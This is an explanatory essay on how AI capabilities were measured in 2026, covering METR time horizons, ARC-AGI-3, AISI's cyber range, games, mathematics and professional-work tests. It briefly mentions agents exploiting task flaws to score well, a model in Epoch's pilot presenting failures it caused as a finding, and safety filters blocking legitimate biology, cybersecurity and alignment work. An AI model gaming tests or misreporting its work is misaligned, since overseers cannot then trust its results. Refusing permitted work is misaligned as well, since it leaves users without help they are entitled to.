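METR's time horizons have also grown faster since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or about seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so quickly.

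By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough for the best models. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If the model solves nearly everything, its horizon lies beyond the available data, and a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

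Longer tasks are also hard to time. Of the 31 tasks in the expanded set that take at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. If three experts each attempted 30 tasks that take 40 hours, the work would total 3,600 hours, or nearly two years for one full-time employee, and some attempts would fail. METR must also check whether agents earned high scores by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it.

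Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than their rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and other uncertainty. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how quickly they double. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the best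 models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

Doublings of the time horizon are also not all equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

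This strengthens the case for a change of pace. On METR's original estimates, the best models passed through most of the easy range in the time from GPT-4 in March 2023 to an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Horizons grew even faster after that, although progress was then on the harder part of the scale. If Fithian is right, the horizon chart overstates the pace of progress in 2023 and 2024 relative to what followed.

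By April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR's researchers added new tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these AI research and development capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

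*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That would be close to the earlier trend. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours in August. The comparison is rough because the starting figure was very uncertain and METR had since changed the mix of tasks. Still, by November there was no sign of the slowdown that *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted.

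### The tilt towards mathematics and programming

This evidence comes disproportionately from mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that showed a speed-up are concentrated in those fields, which developers have deliberately tried to improve and which suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. WeirdML is also a programming test but showed no speed-up, which suggests that subject matter is only part of the explanation.

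METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In later work, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours in programming and six minutes in another job. Even if both horizons double every four months, the shorter one will take more than two years to reach ten hours. If both double every seven months, it will take almost four years. AI can therefore become useful in one occupation years before another, even if its horizons grow at the same rate in both.

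METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while real work often depends on earlier conversations, knowledge of the organisation, and cooperation with others. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test, since a program can pass every automatic check and still need work before anyone would want to use it.

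Combining many tests into one number works best if models that are good at one thing are good at everything, which is only partly true. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It proposes scoring models on four separate skills. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for software engineering and mathematics. On the combined index, a large gain in one skill may look like a modest general improvement, or like a large one if the benchmarks overrepresent that skill.

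METR's November update included tests of judgment. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI. METR's staff rated none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

These results show that the best models' judgment was still weak in at least two areas, even as they completed very long programming tasks. They don't show how fast that judgment was improving, because that would require running the same tests on older models. A score of zero can also hide progress. If the designs had gone from hopeless to nearly useful in a year, METR's staff would still have counted none as useful, just as strict scoring hid the gradual improvement in arithmetic. Researchers could measure improvement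 better by grading the designs on a finer scale and repeating the test with each new generation of models.

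## Sudden gains on single tests

Steady progress on the ECI can look abrupt on a single test, such as ARC-AGI, especially if the test's questions are all about equally difficult. Suppose they are exactly equal in difficulty and the test's slope in the ECI formula, *a*, is 2. A model whose ability is two units below that difficulty should score 1 ÷ (1 + e^4), or about 2%, and a model two units above it should score about 98%.

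Suppose a second test has the same average difficulty, but its questions fall into nine equal-sized groups spaced two units apart, from eight units below the average to eight above.

| Ability relative to average difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if all questions are equally difficult | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Score if difficulties are widely spread | 39% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 61% |

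If ability rises steadily by four units over a year, the first test goes from seemingly hopeless to nearly solved. Its score rises 96 points, 76 of them in the middle six months. The second test's score rises 22 points at an even pace.

Real tests often resemble the first one, because designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A sudden gain is therefore weak evidence of a sudden advance in ability. It is stronger evidence if no other model scored in between, the testers kept the conditions the same, and the scoring gave credit for partial progress.

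### One new model on many tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts them at 162 and 166 on the ECI, a modest difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives scores for both models on dozens of tests, including these:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
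|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| OpenScore String Quartets (reading sheet music) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many tests combined) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

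A forecast based only on the change in the combined indexes would have been about right for the life sciences but badly wrong for sheet music. These are OpenAI's own figures, and each is the model's best score at any level of effort, as Fortune (2026) points out. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores also come from different test conditions.

Most of these tests are too new to have a trend, so nobody can say how many years of progress the gains equal. There is a forecast for one related measure, the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at about 30 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the same figure using only mathematics. The same researchers had forecast from data up to April 2026 that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

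That puts Astra roughly three years ahead of trend, compared with nine months for the first reasoning models. The estimate is shaky because the tests include few long tasks and Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. But it is a good reason to think that one ability can jump well ahead of its trend while the broad indexes hardly move.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

AISI tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks without human help. The hardest network, Zero Energy, represents a well-defended company and, unlike earlier networks, has no planted weakness. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected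 the test to last much longer.

A single network has only one overall difficulty, so it is an extreme case of the first test in the example above. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close Sol came to passing. Astra's 11 successes out of 11 don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 76% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

Results on an easier network suggest that there was progress before Astra. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos broke into that network in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 3. Success rates were still rising at AISI's limit on computing per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have led to higher scores.

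The security company Irregular tested Sol and Astra on challenges of varying difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. This is fast progress for two months, but far from a jump from 0% to 100%. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for AI.

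According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested the models with their safeguards against misuse switched off. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies.

Now that the success rate has reached its ceiling, time and cost are better measures of progress. The typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

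### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A model scores well if it completes the levels in as few actions as people needed. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, set that standard by testing about 500 members of the public.

Frontier models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

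OpenAI objected that the test's harness limited its model's performance. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test on the public games in which Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. With no change to the model, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

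ARC Prize replied that a standard harness keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder. When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness and with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the one with memory features is closer to what customers get.

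The headline rise from 7.8% to 99.9% therefore reflects both a better model and a better harness. The gain was 55 points with the standard harness and about 62 with OpenAI's settings. However, Sol's score with OpenAI's settings came from the public games, which seem easier than those ARC Prize uses for official scores.

That is still more than one would expect from the ECI. On a test with the slope that Epoch AI estimated for the original ARC-AGI, a four-point gain in ability would have raised 7.8% to only about 16%. ARC Prize suggests a reason. It had expected models to need far more actions than people even in games the models solved, but found that models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. If understanding is close to all or nothing, scores can rise very quickly.

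Other models scored in between. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% on the day of Astra's release. By mid-October, OpenAI and Google each had another model above 96%. Google reached that level within six weeks of OpenAI, and Anthropic followed in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored nearly 98%. These results make it less likely that Astra's score depended on a secret known only to OpenAI. Other recent models remained far behind. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, although it got 78% on the previous version of the test.

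Older models may also have been more capable than their official scores suggested. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. In July, before Astra existed, they reported 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% for a combination of two Claude models. These scores are not comparable with official ones because they used the public games and reran the weaker results, but the models apparently already had much of the necessary ability.

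### Two games that models learned to win

Epoch AI also tests models on *Slay the Spire*, a computer game in which players build a deck of cards and fight a long series of battles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went within six months from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs.

Those figures, which make the game look nearly solved, are for the easiest setting. On the hardest, Astra won 17% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, compared with about 85% for top human players. Most other models won almost none. Counting only wins hides progress, since a model that loses the last battle gets the same score as one that loses the first.

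The game is nearly ten years old, and models' training data includes a lot about it. Epoch therefore tested models on the 2026 sequel, which the training data covers less. Astra won 35% of runs on the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Top players win about 95%. Prior exposure to the game may have helped, but it can't explain all of the progress.

For a few months, the board game *Earthborne Rangers* seemed to show a lasting weakness in AI models. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, and let models play it repeatedly and take notes to see whether they learned from experience. In July 2026, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported no improvement over 30 games. An expert human achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than the models did.

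Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising that researcher's work, reports that Astra then got a perfect score on more than half its attempts. In this small, clear case, a single insight caused a large jump. Astra had found a way to use one card to avoid many of the game's difficulties. The best human player had found the same trick, but earlier models had played the card without using its full potential.

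Epoch banned the card, but scores did not return to their old level. When Epoch checked several other leading models, they lost little without the card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, since Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best players.

Epoch tests whether a model learns from practice by comparing its results after ten games with its results when it plays only two, since a high score alone doesn't show learning. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, in one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other frontier models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

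Epoch changed its methods several times during these months. It began to count the better of the last two games instead of an average, and different memory settings changed some models' scores by up to 13 percentage points. The size of the rise is therefore uncertain, but models can clearly do something now they could not do in July.

Scores on some tests were still low in late 2026. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12% on a new collection of tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. This score is little guide to how long the test will stay difficult, because scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 started even lower.

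### From mathematics tests to new proofs

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%.

Many models scored in between. OpenAI's launch table gives 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, so Astra accounts for only the last part of the increase. (The table briefly gave 78% for Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.) Epoch also revised the problems between the first score and the last, so the two are not strictly comparable. Models get credit only for a correct final answer, so the scores may not have shown their early progress.

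The climb was still unusually fast. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, scores on a test with the original ARC-AGI's slope would take more than two years to rise from 5% to 97.6%. Perhaps the problems were more alike in difficulty than ARC-AGI's, or ability in mathematics rose faster than general ability. Jaeho Lee's figures somewhat support the second explanation, since Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index.

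Progress in mathematical research is harder to graph, because a proof with one unfixable gap does not prove its theorem. A model could get steadily closer to proving a famous conjecture for years without any visible result. But some problems allow partial progress. For example, mathematicians have long tried to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie close together. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186.

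At the rate implied by that one small step in over a decade, Astra's result equals roughly a century of progress. But one step is too little to establish a rate, and records in mathematics can jump without AI. Human mathematicians cut the same figure from 70 million to 246 in about a year in 2013 and 2014.

The most famous result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

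A count of proofs of the Riemann hypothesis would stay at zero for 167 years and then rise to one. A broader measure is more informative because it includes the lesser problems AI had already been solving. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, by July, and Astra's results on primes followed in September.

This order fits a steady rise in ability, with harder problems coming within reach later. But only a few months separate the results, and nobody has a scale for how much harder one open problem is than another. Alpöge's guidance also makes it hard to know how much of the advance came from the model. The proof shows that AI can now contribute to mathematics of the highest importance, but not whether that ability grew smoothly or jumped. We would have much better evidence if experts ranked a list of open problems by difficulty and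 successive models then attempted them under the same conditions.

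## Tests on professional work

A computer can check a proof or a program, but someone has to judge whether a training plan is good enough to use. Several groups have tested AI on this kind of work since 2025. The best success rate in each test ranges from zero to more than 70%. Differences between models can't explain this range, because the highest scores come from models released in 2025 and the lowest from much stronger models released in late 2026.

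### Thousands of written tasks

The study by Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, covers the widest range of occupations. It starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of 18,786 tasks that make up American jobs. GPT-4 selected the 62.6% of tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned each of these into specific scenarios of about 150 words that included all the necessary facts.

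The researchers gave these scenarios to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and told them to answer in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers on the scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the answers. The data cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 scenarios and 60,845 ratings.

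In one five-minute task, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write three bills by hand. A $12 plate of calamari is half price and split between two of the bills, so each should include $3. One model put $6 on both, which overcharged the table by $6.48 including tax. Another model got all three bills right. One of the longest tasks, which takes about a week, is to design a nine-month programme that prepares factory workers to become supervisors, on a budget of $150,000.

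Overall, 60% of the answers were usable without edits. Surprisingly, the length of the task made little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

*ln(success rate ÷ failure rate) = constant − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length)*

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is 0.41 when 60% of answers succeed. For a task ten times as long, it falls to 0.14, which corresponds to a success rate of about 53%, a drop of only 6.6 percentage points.

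The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose steadily, from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The models were much less useful to anyone who needed more reliability, because they never reached an 80% success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes.

Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models differed from smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training, not just greater size, to combine the parts of a long task.

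### Slow change for workers, fast growth in task length

The same data imply that the length of task a frontier model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. This is consistent with a gain of ten points in more than a year because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success rate corresponds to a large increase in task length.

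Among frontier models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year, while a tenfold increase in task length lowered them by 0.31. A year of progress therefore made up for an increase in length of

10^(0.41 ÷ 0.31) ≈ 22 times

or one doubling every 2.7 months. On a task of fixed length, the same progress raised success from 60% to 69%. People who do that task for a living would notice the nine points and not the factor of 22. If the curve were completely flat, the slightest improvement would make the doubling time almost zero. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

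METR's time horizons come from a much steeper curve. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27. The curve for a single model is probably steeper still, because METR's 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about −2. The table compares what workers would see on each curve, assuming METR's horizons double every four months.

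| Success rate now | MIT curve, after one year | MIT curve, after two years | METR curve, after one year | METR curve, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

On METR's curve, a programmer could see AI's failure rate on some kind of task fall from four in five to one in ten within two years, whereas on the MIT curve it would still be nearly two in three.

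Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changes the slope. Wrong estimates of task length could flatten a curve, but to explain the difference, the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of work matters more. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have a definite right result, whereas a manager might accept many different training plans.

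MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) calls crashing waves "the exception, not the rule". This fairly describes the ratings, but programmers could still be one of the exceptions.

### How much the ratings can show

AI models selected the tasks, wrote the scenarios and checked that a language model could complete them using text alone. The raters then rejected any scenario they found unrealistic or unrepresentative. This is a reasonable way to cover thousands of tasks, but it leaves out work that involves finding missing information, using software or dealing with other people over several days.

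The short answers are a particular problem for the longest tasks. A person who spent a week on the supervisor programme would probably write far more than 700 words, including a detailed curriculum, schedules and assessment forms, while the model only had to describe its approach. If an outline for a week's work is about as easy to write as an outline for an afternoon's, the curve will look flatter than it would for the finished work. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could also have had the opposite effect, by making the answers to long tasks worse. They add that 84% of answers stayed under 600 words, so most models had room to write more.

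Disagreement among raters could also flatten the curve. Suppose raters wrongly reject a fifth of the good answers and wrongly accept a fifth of the bad ones. A true fall in success from 90% to 60% would then look like a fall from 74% to 56%, or 18 points instead of 30. Errors of this size would hide a substantial part of the effect of length, but they would not make METR's slope as flat as the MIT study's.

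If the trend continues, frontier models will give minimally sufficient answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length, and better answers than an average worker to 78–91%. The projection extends a straight line in the log-odds from only six quarters of data. Mertens and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The broad benchmarks showed no slowdown in 2026, so the projection may not be an upper bound. The same line implies about 81% on 90-minute tasks at the end of 2026, which the researchers could check by running current models on the old scenarios.

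### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. According to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, GPT-4o scored 12.4%, GPT-5 scored 38.8%, and GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, scored 70.9%, or 74.1% in its Pro version.

Towards AI describes this as going from "skilled intern" to "senior manager", which is a poor description because a senior manager decides what work needs doing, while GDPval gives the model its tasks. Counting ties as successes also raises the score. If a model and a professional were equally good and tied on a fifth of the tasks, the model would win 40%, tie on 20% and score 60%.

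The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

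When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) and others reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July. According to 新智元, that figure came from the 218 projects Fable 5 had attempted before US export controls interrupted the testing. The 15.8% score corresponds to 38 successes out of all 240 projects.

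The odds of success therefore rose about sevenfold in nine months, while in the MIT study the odds for frontier models rose by about half in a year. Some of the RLI gain came from better testing conditions. For the July results, the testers gave agents more than 30 professional programs and added a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for most models. But the large difference in pace suggests that the slow rise in the MIT ratings may not apply to whole projects. The intermediate scores suggest a fast climb rather than a single leap.

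An agent that completes some projects may still not be worth hiring. At a 15.8% success rate and an average price of $600 per project, Fable 5 would earn about $95 per attempt. It would lose money if its attempts cost more than that on average, even without counting the time people spend sorting good work from bad. This is a rough estimate, because its actual costs may be below the $150 limit and the projects it completes may be worth more or less than average.

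Sorting good work from bad can be difficult. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see this. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human judgments of older AI models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure. It still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them but not for deciding whether a client would pay.

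### Specialist work and refusals

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis designed GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, to be hard for the best models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy, as they say GDPval does. Many jobs don't need the most expensive model, so the researchers prefer fields where a better model is worth paying for, such as chip design, finance and materials science, and leave out government and real estate.

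Within four weeks of GDPx's release on 1 November 2026, the best score had risen from 12% to 19.3%, which GPT-6.2 Astra achieved. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and Google's best model 10.9%. These scores don't measure the share of specialist work that AI can do, because the designers wanted low scores that would leave room for improvement, and because legal and financial tasks by default give no credit for partly correct work.

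Some of the failures are refusals, because OpenAI and Anthropic use safety filters that sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. This second ranking is a better measure of capability, but the first is closer to measuring usefulness, since a biologist whose request is blocked gets no help however capable the model is.

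### When Epoch stopped making its own charts

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI. It failed all of the tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes repeating this kind of test regularly to see how quickly AI improves at the tasks people do at work.

Epoch later expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

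*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the models missed also tended to be the harder ones. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

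In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted the rest of the report could easily have believed this finding too. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to check how Astra set up the experiment, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

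Epoch had included a task on making basic charts, but removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

Hypothetical times illustrate why AI was useful for the chart but not for the experiment. If a chart takes 30 minutes by hand, and writing the instructions and checking the result takes 10, using AI saves time on average once it succeeds more than a third of the time. At an 80% success rate, it saves an average of 14 minutes per chart. If an experiment takes eight hours by hand, and instructing the AI and checking its work properly takes six, AI must succeed 75% of the time to break even. A mistake that the checker misses could also put a false claim into print. Finding the true figures would require timing Epoch's staff, and measuring whether AI makes workers faster in general takes randomised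 trials.

The threshold can also fall between two very similar tasks. Fable 5.1 was good enough to take over one kind of chart but not another. When Epoch asked it to design a graphic in Epoch's house style and supplied plenty of examples, the model included so much information that the result was hard to read. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

Removing the task that AI had mastered makes the results look a little worse than they are. If solved tasks are always dropped from a test, AI can appear to fail at everything for years, even while the test's owners are giving it one job after another.

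In November, Epoch tested six more models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which share the record on the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. Epoch's verdict had not changed since GPT-6 Astra, despite about four months' worth of progress on the ECI.

### Why the results differ

The best results from each test show how little the overall scores have in common.

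| Test | What the AI gets | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | A short scenario with all the facts | An experienced worker would use the text without edits | About 70% on 90-minute tasks (2025) |
| GDPval | An assignment from one of 44 occupations | An expert finds it at least as good as a professional's work | 74.1% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Judges find it at least as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
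| GDPx | Hard tasks from 11 fields | Varies by field, with no partial credit in law and finance | 19.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | What a new employee would get | The work meets every requirement for an employee | 65% of requirements, no task passed (October 2026) |

Task length probably explains little of the gap between the MIT study and the RLI. On the MIT curve, going from 90 minutes to the RLI's median of 11.5 hours would lower a 70% success rate only to about 65%. The Center for AI Safety also finds that success within the RLI doesn't fall as projects get longer, and may rise slightly. In minutes, models can finish some digital art or programming work that would take a person hours, but they fail at shorter jobs such as transcribing music. The pattern within the RLI is uncertain because GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20. Still, the results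 of two very different tests indicate that outside programming, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

Context and tools probably matter more. The models in the MIT study received every fact they needed and only had to write. In the RLI, agents had to open a client's files, operate professional software and deliver something in the right format. In Epoch's tests, agents also had to work out an organisation's unwritten standards from examples, which was one of the things they did worst.

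Stricter grading also lowers scores. In the MIT study, raising the standard from minimally sufficient to average-worker quality lowers success by about ten points. The RLI's standard is close to average-worker quality, so strictness alone would explain perhaps ten points of the gap between its score and the MIT study's. Epoch is stricter still and requires everything to be right, so work that is 65% acceptable counts as a complete failure. Such a draft may still be useful to an employee, even though it isn't good enough for an employer to do without one.

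The tests also cover different shares of a job. The MIT study's highest success rate, 69%, was in installation, maintenance and repair, where it tested only the writing a worker might do, not the repairs. If every O*NET task that GPT-4 screened out counts as a failure, the 60% success rate falls to about 38% of listed tasks. The 38% is not a share of working time, because many of the remaining tasks are only partly text, and the calculation gives a monthly form the same weight as daily work.

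## Which abilities already have economic use

The evidence of economic use is strongest for writing and programming, and weakest for physical work. Usage records show which tasks people choose to give AI, whereas tests of professional work use tasks that researchers choose. Productivity trials measure whether AI helps people with their work.

### What the usage records count

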